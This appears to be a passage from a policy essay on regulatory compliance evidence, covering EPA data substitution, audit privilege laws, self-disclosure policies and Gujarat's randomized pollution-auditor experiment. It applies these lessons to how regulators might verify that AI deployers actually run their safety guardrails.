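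The company also kept two sets of books. Inspectors could read the official examination book, but some hazards appeared only in an internal set kept for production and maintenance. Managers who hide a problem from a regulator may still need a record of it to run the business. An investigator checking whether a deployer's guardrail was working should therefore ask for the engineers' fault reports and internal messages as well as the compliance log.

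MSHA received no safety complaint about conditions underground at Upper Big Branch in the roughly four years before the explosion, even though the agency ran an anonymous hotline. Miners testified that managers had threatened their jobs. A regulator that relies on whistleblowers could easily have mistaken the lack of complaints for evidence that the mine was safe.

### Charging for missing data

The EPA treats missing readings differently in its Acid Rain Program, which covers mostly power plants. Instruments continuously measure each plant's sulphur dioxide emissions, and the plant needs tradeable allowances to cover them. When a plant captures less than 90 per cent of its hourly data, the program fills each missing hour with the highest value from the previous 720 hours (30 days).

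Suppose a plant usually emits one ton an hour and its worst recent hour was three tons. If its data capture has fallen below 90 per cent and it loses another 100 hours of readings, each missing hour is counted as three tons. The plant then needs allowances for 300 tons, when measuring would probably have shown about 100, so it has good reason to repair its instruments quickly. It would still gain from a gap if it expected to emit more than three tons an hour, so the substitute value works best when it is worse than any result the firm might be hiding.

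Compliance in the program is nearly perfect, and Mu and colleagues report that the substitution rule is believed to be the reason. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the program also differs from ordinary air monitoring in its continuous instruments and its market for allowances. For ordinary air monitors, the economists suggest the milder remedy of estimating missing readings from other monitors within 20 miles. This method predicted fine-particle levels well on days when the true reading was available, but it could fill only 39 per cent of the gaps. It also wouldn't transfer easily to guardrails, because one bank's rate of harmful answers is little help in estimating another's.

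A rule that replaces missing data with unfavourable values would be easier to apply to AI. The regulator would first need a count of requests that doesn't come from the guardrail, such as one taken from the model developer's bill to the deployer. It would then look for a record that the required check ran on each request. For every request without one, it would assume the highest rate of harmful answers that the check had found in any hour of the past 30 days.

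Suppose a deployer produces a million answers a month. It doesn't run its output check on 300,000 streamed answers, and another 7,000 go unchecked because of timeouts. The check finds one harmful answer in every 1,000 it examines, but in the worst recent hour the rate was 2 per cent.

| Rule and conduct | Harmful answers counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator ignores the gaps | 693 of 693,000 | 0.10% |
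| Regulator assumes the worst recent rate | 6,833 of 1,000,000 | 0.68% |
| Same rule, but the deployer now checks streamed answers | 1,133 of 1,000,000 | 0.11% |

If the regulator ignores gaps, the deployer gains nothing from checking its streamed answers. Under the substitution rule, checking them cuts its reported rate by more than four-fifths. The rule also discourages failing open during an outage, because a request the deployer lets through unchecked counts against it, while a blocked request produces no answer to count.

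The regulator would not have to prove why a record was missing. The government lost the dispute over coal-dust filters because it could not show that mine operators had caused the white marks deliberately. Under this rule, a timeout and a deliberate shutdown would count equally against the deployer. An allowance for brief outages would make the rule less harsh on companies with accidental faults. But a generous allowance would bring back the problem with the air monitors, since a deployer allowed to skip a quarter of its checks could skip those most likely to give bad results.

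A deployer could exploit substitution by using a guardrail that detects very little harm. The recorded rate of harm would be low even in the worst hour, so the penalty for missing records would be low too. The regulator would therefore also have to test the guardrail on harmful examples that the deployer had not seen.

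## Do audit privileges make self-checks more honest?

Many American states have tried to encourage honest self-audits by protecting companies that do them. Oregon passed the first such law for environmental audits in 1993, and 26 other states followed. These laws offered audit privilege, penalty immunity or both. Audit privilege keeps a company's audit report from regulators and the public, and stops anyone from using it as evidence. Penalty immunity waives the fine for a violation that the company finds and reports itself.

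Suppose a bank's engineers discover that its chatbot's output filter skipped 300,000 answers last month, and they write an internal report. Audit privilege lets the bank refuse to give the regulator the report. This may make the engineers franker with their managers, but outsiders learn nothing from it. Penalty immunity instead spares the bank a fine in exchange for telling the regulator about the lapse.

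Audit privilege doesn't cover information that other laws require a company to report, according to Guerrero and Innes, and a company typically loses the privilege if it doesn't diligently fix the violation. If the law required the bank to report its coverage every month, privilege would protect the engineers' report but not the monthly figure.

### The argument over the laws

The case for protection begins with a company's ability to inspect itself far more thoroughly than a regulator can. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points and organise at least four million pieces of data to check four Texas plants for leaks, which no visiting inspector could do. If companies avoid such searches for fear that regulators will use the findings against them, as Colorado did with Coors, leaks they could have fixed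 cheaply will continue. Supporters of the laws also argued that more self-auditing would let states manage with fewer inspections.

Environmental groups replied that the laws gave polluters a free pass. The EPA objected that they kept information from the public and made it harder for states to enforce the law. Stoner and Miller (1999), two EPA officials, added in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* that the agency had seldom used audits in enforcement, so industry's fear was based more on perception than reality. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that fears its audits will avoid writing incriminating ones, which leaves regulators with few to use. Fear also affects whether a company audits at all, even if the fear is unjustified.

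States need the EPA's approval to run many federal environmental programmes, which gave the agency strong leverage over them. Federal law requires these states to be able to seek penalties for any violation, and the EPA told them to rely on policies instead of passing immunity laws. As of September 2003, 23 states still had an audit privilege or immunity law, and 21 of them had amended or reinterpreted theirs to satisfy the EPA (Frey and McCollough, 2003, *Cooperation With Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules, and Policies*). One state's law had never taken effect and three others had expired.

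The EPA issued its own Audit Policy in December 1995. Under this policy, it waives the punitive part of a fine when a company reports its own violation, but it can still collect the money the company saved by breaking the rule. The EPA also generally does not recommend prosecution and does not routinely ask for audit reports, but it has never agreed to treat those reports as privileged.

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists nine conditions for a full waiver of the punitive part of an EPA penalty. The company must find the violation through an audit or another systematic check, and the check can't be one that a law or permit required. It must tell the EPA within 21 days and before anyone announces an inspection or a lawsuit. It must normally correct the violation within 60 days, take steps to prevent another, and cooperate with the agency. The same facility can't have had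 a similar violation in the past three years, and the violation can't have caused serious harm or broken an existing order. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75 per cent reduction in the punitive part.

Industry wanted more than this. The policy is only a guideline, so companies can't enforce its promise of leniency, and neighbours or customers can still sue. Companies also disliked having to pay back the economic benefit of a violation, but the EPA had a good reason to insist on it. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a firm that expects an inspection every December. If reporting a violation cancelled the whole fine, the firm could turn off its pollution control each January, "discover" this in November, and keep eleven months of savings. Under the same rule, an AI deployer could skip an expensive safety check, report the lapse before an expected inspection,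 and keep the money it saved.

### Did the laws increase self-auditing?

In 1997 the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers, set out to compare companies under the different rules. The EPA paid for the study but did not write the questions or conduct the interviews. Interviewers spoke to environmental managers at 988 manufacturing plants, 41 per cent of those they approached. All the plants held major pollution permits and reported their toxic releases to the EPA.

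| Plants in states with | Audited themselves four years earlier | Audited themselves at the time of the survey | Had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege and immunity laws | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| An audit policy only | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

The laws had no visible effect on self-auditing. It rose everywhere, and least in the states with laws, although differences this small could be due to chance. Among managers in those states who knew about the law, 62 per cent said it had no effect on their audit programme and 27 per cent said it had a minor effect.

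Stoner and Miller concluded that the advertised benefits of the laws "simply do not exist", but their survey doesn't support so strong a claim. If the three groups were about the same size, sampling error alone could move the difference between any two auditing rates by about six points either way, so the laws might have had a small effect. Most of these large plants were also auditing before the laws passed, which left little room for improvement. The disclosure question is even weaker evidence because it covered any violation a plant had ever disclosed, including before the law passed.

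Among the surveyed plants that did not audit themselves, 47 per cent of those in states with laws said a very important reason was the risk that regulators would obtain the report and use it against them, compared with 36 per cent in states with only a policy. If the laws had reassured companies, we would expect the percentage to be lower in states with laws. But few plants did no auditing, so these percentages are based on small numbers, and states where companies were already more afraid may have been more likely to pass a law.

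Guerrero and Innes tracked toxic air emissions from 93 industries across the fifty states between 1989 and 2003, and compared how emissions changed as states adopted different privilege and immunity laws. Their method controls for fixed differences between states and industries, and for national trends. In their simpler model, privilege was associated with 15.7 per cent lower emissions and complete immunity with 11.7 per cent higher emissions. In a model that also accounted for the previous year's emissions, the figures were 8.1 per cent lower and 4.5 per cent higher. EPA-style limited immunity was associated with lower emissions, most clearly where states offered it only to small businesses.

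Their explanation is that a company with privilege can examine itself without writing evidence for a prosecutor, but can still be fined if an inspector finds the violation. They argue that complete immunity weakens the company's incentive to prevent violations. Like emissions, inspections fell under privilege (by 5 to 15 per cent) and rose under complete immunity (by 7 to 17 per cent).

These results can fit with the survey's. The surveyed states with audit protection laws generally offered both privilege and immunity, and Guerrero and Innes's estimates for the two nearly cancel out, leaving emissions about 4 per cent lower. That explains why such laws might have little effect on pollution, but not why they didn't increase auditing, which both protections should encourage. Privilege could make audit records franker without increasing the number of audits. The survey would have missed that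 change, because it counted a yearly audit the same whether staff wrote down everything they found or only what seemed safe to record.

But nobody observed that step, because the survey did not measure pollution and Guerrero and Innes did not measure auditing. Only four states had privilege without any immunity, so the estimate for privilege alone depends heavily on them. States that passed privilege laws may also have been changing in other ways, although the study controls for the Republican share of the vote and other factors.

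The study is also limited by its emissions data, which came from the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, a collection of plants' own reports. If immunity encouraged plants to correct reports that had left out some of their releases, recorded emissions would rise even though the air was no dirtier. If privilege made companies more secretive, recorded emissions might fall. Neither explanation is proven, but the study can't separate a change in pollution from a change in how honestly plants reported it, which is what an outsider most needs to know.

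### What companies confessed to

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the Audit Policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The EPA presented the total as proof of the policy's success. Pfaff and colleagues found that 511 of the 600 violations described in an EPA newsletter were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell state agencies and local fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

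GTE was not unusual. Pfaff and colleagues compared all the violations disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those in the EPA's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations but only 17 per cent of the ordinary ones. Before any leniency, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, $17,800 for one in the EPA's administrative cases, and $527,236 for one in its court cases. Even under the same law, disclosed violations usually carried lower fines.

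Part of the explanation is in how the policy reduces fines. Let g be the punitive share of the fine, so that a confession costs (1 − g)f. The earlier condition for confessing, s ≤ rf, then becomes

g ≥ 1 − r

Whether confessing saves a company money depends on the chance of detection and the punitive share of the fine, not on the fine's size. With a 4 per cent chance of detection, the punitive share must be at least 96 per cent. A company saves very little by not filing a form, so nearly all of that fine is punitive. GTE's punitive share was 98 per cent, with $2.38 million waived by the EPA and an economic benefit of $52,264. A factory that put off buying pollution equipment may have saved half the value of its fine, in which case confessing would save it money only if the chance of detection were at least 50 per cent.

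The same rule would favour early confessions from deployers. In the earlier example, an output check costs $60,000 a year and silence costs the deployer $80,000 on average. A deployer that has left the check off would pay $60,000 to confess after one year and $120,000 after two. Beyond 16 months, saying nothing costs less on average than confessing, so the regulator is least likely to hear about the longest lapses.

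The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, which keeps some of the worst cases out of the total. Pfaff and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some companies disclose minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones. They had no direct evidence of this, but Stafford's findings make it plausible. Hazardous waste facilities that disclosed a violation were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and the benefit was larger for facilities with poor records. An AI deployer could similarly try to draw attention away from a disabled output filter by reporting badly labelled logs.

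### Do companies that confess behave better?

A regulator might reasonably inspect a company less after it confesses to a violation if the confession showed that it was policing itself well. Toffel and Short tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), using facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had used the Audit Policy with about 19,300 that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement in each of the previous two years.

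They then counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. After disclosing, facilities had 20 per cent fewer of these releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year. Before the match year, facilities in the sample had averaged 1.7. The improvement was 23 per cent at facilities with clean recent records and 7 per cent at those with recent violations or enforcement actions, though the smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

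Regulators inspected the disclosing facilities 17 per cent less often. Facilities with clean records shared in this reduction, while those with poor records got no measurable reduction. Stafford found nearly the opposite, with poor performers getting the larger reward. The first study covered air pollution law and Stafford's covered hazardous waste law, and regulators may have treated disclosures differently under each. If so, inspecting less after a disclosure is safe under one programme but gives facilities an easy way to avoid inspection under another.

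The journal version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), again reports that disclosing firms improved their compliance and environmental performance, and concludes that the relief they received was warranted. Matching can't show that disclosure caused the improvement. A plant with a new and more careful manager might both disclose violations and have fewer spills. The cause hardly matters to a regulator choosing where to send inspectors, because disclosure predicts better performance either way, but it matters a lot to a legislature that hopes leniency will make careless companies careful. The plants also reported their own accidental releases, so some of the apparent improvement could be a change in reporting.

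### Do inspections prompt confessions?

Leniency should work best where inspectors are active, and most of the evidence supports this. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites an earlier study by the same researchers, which found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the EPA had singled them out for attention. It also cites work by Stretesky and Gabriel, who found more disclosure of air pollution violations in industries and regions with many inspections. Stafford found that frequently inspected hazardous waste facilities disclosed more.

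*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (Stretesky, 2006) is the main dissent. It found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the policy. The study compared 551 companies that disclosed a violation in 1999 or 2000 with 551 drawn at random from those the EPA had caught. This comparison probably hides some of the effect. The EPA catches many companies by inspecting them, so the comparison group would have had many inspections too. The two groups could therefore have similar inspection records even if inspections push some companies to disclose.

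Two EPA campaigns support the view that audit privileges make self-checks more honest. In 1996 the agency wrote to 22 steel mills in the Midwest, offering them the Audit Policy's terms and telling them that inspections would begin in 1997. Twelve disclosed violations, and the EPA waived their penalties. In Missouri, it gave rock-crushing companies three months to admit that they had skipped required emissions tests. Forty-five came forward, with violations at 70 plants, and paid an average of about $20,000 each. The last company that the EPA pursued for not coming forward paid about $400,000. Given those penalties, a company that puts its chance of getting caught above 5 per cent would expect to save money by confessing.

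Neither campaign had a comparison group, and Stoner and Miller chose them as examples of success. Still, the campaigns contrast usefully with the Norwegian regulator's letter, which apparently had no effect on importers who could expect just a warning for a first violation. The steel mills faced fines, knew when the inspectors were coming, and could avoid the fines by disclosing their violations first.

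### Testing AI behind lawyers' privilege

AI companies can get something close to audit privilege by testing their systems through lawyers. Suppose the bank's law firm hires a red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The team discovers that the output filter misses every streamed answer and reports this to the law firm, which then advises the bank on its legal position. American courts generally don't let an opponent obtain confidential legal advice, and this protection can extend to a report the lawyers needed to give that advice. It is less likely to cover a test the bank would have run anyway for engineering reasons.

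Lawyers' privilege covers what the bank and its lawyers tell each other, but not the underlying facts. Someone suing the bank could still ask for the gateway's logs and find the skipped answers there. The state audit privileges have the same limit, but unlike them, lawyers' privilege typically survives even if the bank never fixes the filter. The bank can lose the protection by showing the report to outsiders, which gives it a reason to keep the report from a regulator or an independent auditor who might have learned from it.

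Guerrero and Innes's results offer some support for protecting this kind of testing, but they come from a setting with much more public information. The plants in their study had to report their toxic releases every year, whatever their private audits contained. Privilege hid a company's diagnosis of its problems, but its release figures were still public. Most AI deployers have no duty to publish their coverage or their rate of harmful answers. If a deployer's test results are privileged and it publishes nothing else, outsiders have no figures to question.

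### Texas's safe harbour

Texas has gone further and written a form of immunity into its AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, following state agencies' guidelines or, if a further condition is met, a risk review.

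The Texas defence is closest to the complete immunity that some states gave polluters, which Guerrero and Innes linked to higher emissions. It may be even more generous, because environmental immunity rewarded companies for telling the regulator, whereas the Texas defence, as the law firm describes it, depends on how the company found the violation. If a company can use the defence without having told anyone, it could keep quiet about a violation it found in testing and produce the test results only if the attorney general sued. The defence would then encourage testing, which has some value, but give outsiders no more information.

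The defence will seldom apply to a lapsed guardrail, because the law covers so little. Ferraro and Saber (2025) explain in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the law prohibits only a few intentional harms, though it also expands the state's powers to investigate. A deployer whose filter times out for a month has probably not broken it. It would also be odd for a deployer to discover its own intentional violation through a red-team test, though a large company might learn this way what one of its departments had done on purpose.

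Texas separately gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them. A company that uses this right must report the fix, supply documents to support it, and change its internal policies to prevent further violations, so the attorney general at least gets a record. But the Texas rule lets a company wait until it is notified, while the EPA's Audit Policy rewards only companies that come forward before the regulator does. Colorado's similar rule also lets companies wait, but it has an expiry date and the Texas rule does not.

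An AI rule modelled on the Audit Policy would require more of the bank. Suppose its engineers find on 1 March that the filter has been skipping streamed answers for ten months, saving $5,000 a month. The bank would have to tell the regulator by 22 March, fix the filter by 30 April and pay the $50,000 it saved. The regulator would waive the rest of the fine, which is the punitive share. Because a safety check is cheap compared with a $2 million fine, that share would be 97.5 per cent, enough to make confession worthwhile at a 4 per cent chance of detection.

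Some of the EPA's conditions would work badly for guardrails. If the law already required the bank to monitor its coverage, a lapse found through that monitoring would not count as a voluntary discovery, and the bank would gain nothing by reporting it unless the rule made an exception. The exclusion for serious harm would be harder to apply to the bank than to a factory. A factory can often establish what leaked and where it went, but the bank's filter never examined the skipped answers, so the bank could not tell the regulator whether they had hurt anyone unless it had kept them and went back to check.

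## When do third-party auditors tell the truth?

An outside auditor is more trustworthy than the firm it audits only if it has better reasons to tell the truth. The best evidence on what gives an auditor those reasons is an experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers changed the rules for pollution auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants. Under the old rules, which stayed in place at the rest, plants chose and paid their own auditors, and 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The new rules cut these false passes by 80 per cent.

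### Audits sold below cost

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because inspections seemed to have failed. Each year, plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a certified private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

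The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

Audits sold for so little that many auditors seem not to have done the work. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At these prices, an auditor who took every required sample would lose money. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them, but it lost the case.

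To check the auditors' reports, the researchers paid for back-checks, unannounced repeat measurements of the same pollutants at the same places. At plants under the old rules, 56 per cent of back-check readings were within the limit, while auditors had reported about 85 per cent. For dust in boiler gas, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the back-check readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose a number in that range, because it passes without looking implausibly low.

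Plants cleaning up for the audit is unlikely to be the main reason audits and back-checks differed, though some may have done so because they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were. Emissions vary too much for a plant to keep them just under the limit at will. Plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates and had more reason to clean up for them, yet their audits and back-checks differed much less.

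### Four changes at once

The researchers picked 233 plants at random for the new rules, which ran in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each plant an auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit and leave a small margin.

Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would check. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same.

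Auditors have many clients, so one that routinely invents readings will probably be back-checked at some point, even if the chance is only 20 per cent per visit. Over ten such visits, if the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 89 per cent. This is an advantage of supervising auditors over inspecting plants. The regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, but only a few dozen audit firms worked at the ones in the study.

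Under the new rules, the share of readings falsely reported as passing fell from 29 per cent to about 5 per cent. The auditors still misreported some results. They recorded 39 per cent of dust readings as just under the limit, while back-checks found 14 per cent in that range.

### One auditor, two kinds of report

The same audit firms reported a pollutant within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The researchers could make this comparison because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Firms volunteered for the scheme, and those that preferred to sell passing results could have stayed away, but that would not explain why the same firm reported differently under the two sets of rules.

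The firms' character therefore cannot explain the result. The extra income and the knowledge that researchers were watching cannot explain it either, because each should have made a firm more honest with all its clients. A regulator could thoroughly vet AI auditors for integrity and still get false reports if deployers kept choosing and paying the auditors.

A stricter comparison matches each audit reading with the back-check of the same plant. In this comparison, the same firms underreported pollution about half as much under the new rules. But it uses far fewer readings, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

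### Which change did the work?

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. A plant that can pick its auditor will avoid strict ones, even if the auditor is paid from a central pool. An auditor who is assigned by lottery but paid too little can't afford to take the samples. An auditor who is paid well can keep the fee and invent the readings if nobody checks them.

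The researchers' cost estimates suggest that auditors could still earn more by inventing results than by doing the work properly. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the average old price, but proper audits cost about 26,000 more than auditors had been spending. In the second year, an auditor who invented everything and fell into the lowest pay band would keep 35,000 rupees, while an honest one in the top band would have 26,500 left after the extra costs. These are averages, and some plants were cheaper to audit, but most auditors probably had another reason to do the work, such as fear of losing their certificate or their place in the scheme.

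The timing of the reports suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, with no jump at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy, because auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at such plants.

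Gujarat later adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the experiment, in 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and in January 2015 it introduced them. 3ie's list does not include the accuracy bonus. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, says software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence who audits whom. J-PAL gives no figures for how accurate the audits have been since. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

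### Did the plants clean up?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, which J-PAL puts at 28 per cent. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment, one standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations there would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

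The average improvement came mostly from water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The gains were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, and the average depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued against the cap because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also dirty.

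The dirtiest plants responded most because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent where it was under one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report.

Audits also can't expose a plant that never files one. About three in ten plants submitted no report in a given year, under either set of rules. Some said the requirement didn't apply to them, much as New York employers can decide that the city's bias-audit law doesn't cover their hiring software. Under the old rules, the plants that didn't file seem to have included some especially dirty ones.

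### Can a good name keep an auditor honest?

Verra runs the world's largest registry of voluntary carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their own emissions. The projects that generate the credits pay their own auditors. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* defends this arrangement as normal in finance, food safety and most other fields, and asks who else would pay. It argues that auditors' independence depends on how they are overseen, not on who pays them. Defenders of client-paid auditing can also argue that an auditor can't sell audits nobody believes, so it should protect its reputation even when a client would prefer a more favourable report.

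The reputation argument can be tested in Gujarat's old audit market, where plants hired their own auditors. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used back-checks to rate 17 of these audit firms. Fifteen appeared to underreport pollution, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The firms ranged from no bias to underreporting by 1.5 standard deviations, so some accurate auditors were surviving even though most clients wanted leniency.

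More accurate auditors may even have earned more. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12 per cent more than one at the 25th, though with 17 firms this could be chance. The more accurate firm's clients also received about a fifth fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders. The researchers' best explanation is that relatively clean plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they were clean.

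An auditor's reputation for strictness therefore matters mainly to clients with good results to report. Suppose 40 of 100 deployers run their output filter on nearly every answer, and 60 skip it on streamed answers. The 40 might pay for a strict auditor. The 60 would look for a lenient one, and all 100 would end up with a certificate. A customer who knew which auditors were strict could still learn something from a deployer's choice, because hiring a lenient one would look bad. But few customers could know this unless somebody had checked the auditors' work and published the results.

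An auditor's good reputation can also protect plants that pollute. Plants with accurate auditors had fewer penalties even when researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, so the pattern can't be explained only by clean plants choosing accurate auditors. The regulator may have been more lenient with plants whose auditors it trusted. If so, an auditor that had earned trust through honest work could later sell that protection to a polluting plant.

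Credit ratings give little reason to think that large, famous auditors are more honest because they have more reputation to lose. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Factory inspections and carbon credits

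Clothing brands and other buyers commission audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers worldwide and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. Audit teams also reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or were all men.

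The result on payment agrees with Gujarat's, but it is weaker evidence because the payer wasn't randomly assigned, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories. The result on training is harder to attribute to differences between factories, unless buyers send their best auditors to the worst ones. It also suggests that a poorly trained auditor may miss a violation such as a blocked fire exit even with perfect incentives. AI audits may have the same problem, since few people yet have experience auditing guardrails.

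In another study from 2016, Short and colleagues found that suppliers improved more when auditors were highly trained and monitoring was cooperative. But the study drew on the audits themselves, so a fall in recorded violations could mean safer factories or more lenient auditors. Back-checks would help to distinguish the two.

Carbon credits are a harder case. The owner of a forest project, for example, claims credits for trees that loggers would otherwise have cut down, and an auditor reviews the claim before a registry issues the credits. The regulation specialists Coglianese and Giles examined 95 projects on the Verra registry that Verra or earlier research had already identified as seriously overclaiming. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports their finding that 64 per cent of the auditors still active with Verra in December 2024 had approved at least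 one of these projects. Giles called this "evidence of a structural problem", according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025).

The 64 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. The 95 projects make up about 4 per cent of the 2,485 on Verra's register, so an auditor that had approved 27 projects picked at random would have a 65 per cent chance of having approved at least one of the 95, even if it was no more careless than other auditors. The figure shows that overclaiming got past many different auditors, but not how often auditors fail. Coglianese said on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* that the figure was never meant to measure how common the problem is.

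Verra replied that four auditors had handled most of the problem projects, that it had suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects, and that some of the other cases involved alleged fraud by the project's owner. Such fraud is at best a partial excuse, since buyers rely on auditors to catch it. The suspensions show that auditors can be penalized for their mistakes. But Giles said that all four auditors who approved the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe, which received up to 30 times the credits it deserved, were still working.

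Coglianese and Giles do not think most of these auditors are lying. They point to experiments in which people told to imagine working for one side of a deal judged the facts in that side's favour, without any payment and without noticing. In another experiment, having to explain their reasoning to a panel made financial auditors side with the client more. If much of the bias is unconscious, ethics training and threats may do little about it. The evidence from Gujarat is more encouraging, because auditors there changed their reports when their incentives changed, but they had been inventing pollution readings, which is hard to do unconsciously.

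The offset market also has no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks. An engineer can return to a factory and sample the same pipe, but nobody can observe what would have happened to a forest without the project. AI audits will include both kinds of question. A second auditor with the same logs should get the same count of answers that the output filter ran on. But whether the filter was strict enough is a judgement, so a lenient auditor could defend almost any conclusion.

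### Independent or merely external

An external auditor works for a different organisation from the firm it audits. Independence requires more, and the Gujarat experiment shows why if its incentives are written as an inequality. Let c be the money an auditor saves by inventing its findings, v the future business it would lose by giving the client an honest bad report, b the chance of a back-check that exposes the invention, and L what exposure would cost it. Honesty pays if

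bL ≥ c + v

Suppose it costs an auditor $40,000 to measure a bank's coverage properly, and the bank's future work is worth another $300,000 to the auditor. If there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will repeat the audit to check it, the penalty for being caught must be at least $1.7 million to deter a false report. If a regulator assigns auditors by lottery and the bank can't reward them in any other way, the required penalty drops to $200,000. If nobody ever repeats the auditor's work, no penalty is large enough to deter a false report.

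Auditors may hope to sell a client other services besides audits. In Gujarat, 44 per cent of plants under the old rules hired an environmental consultant in 2010, paying more on average than an audit cost, and auditors sold consulting too. An AI auditor that also sells guardrails, or advice on installing them, would have a similar reason to keep its client happy, even if it was assigned the audit by lottery.

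India has written some of these conditions into national rules. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment of environmental auditors and forbids them from auditing their own earlier work or holding a financial interest in the project. But another clause lets auditors take assignments from the project's owner, so owners could again shop for a lenient auditor. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in who holds authority.

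| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | What the auditor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The regulator, barely | Its certificate, on paper |
| Gujarat, experiment | A lottery | A central pool, at a flat rate | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Part of its fee, perhaps its certificate |
| Verra | The project's owner | The project's owner, at a negotiated price | Verra's staff, who review every audit | Its right to audit Verra projects |
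| India, 2025 rules | A lottery, but owners may also commission audits | Left to later guidelines | A designated agency | Its certificate or registration |

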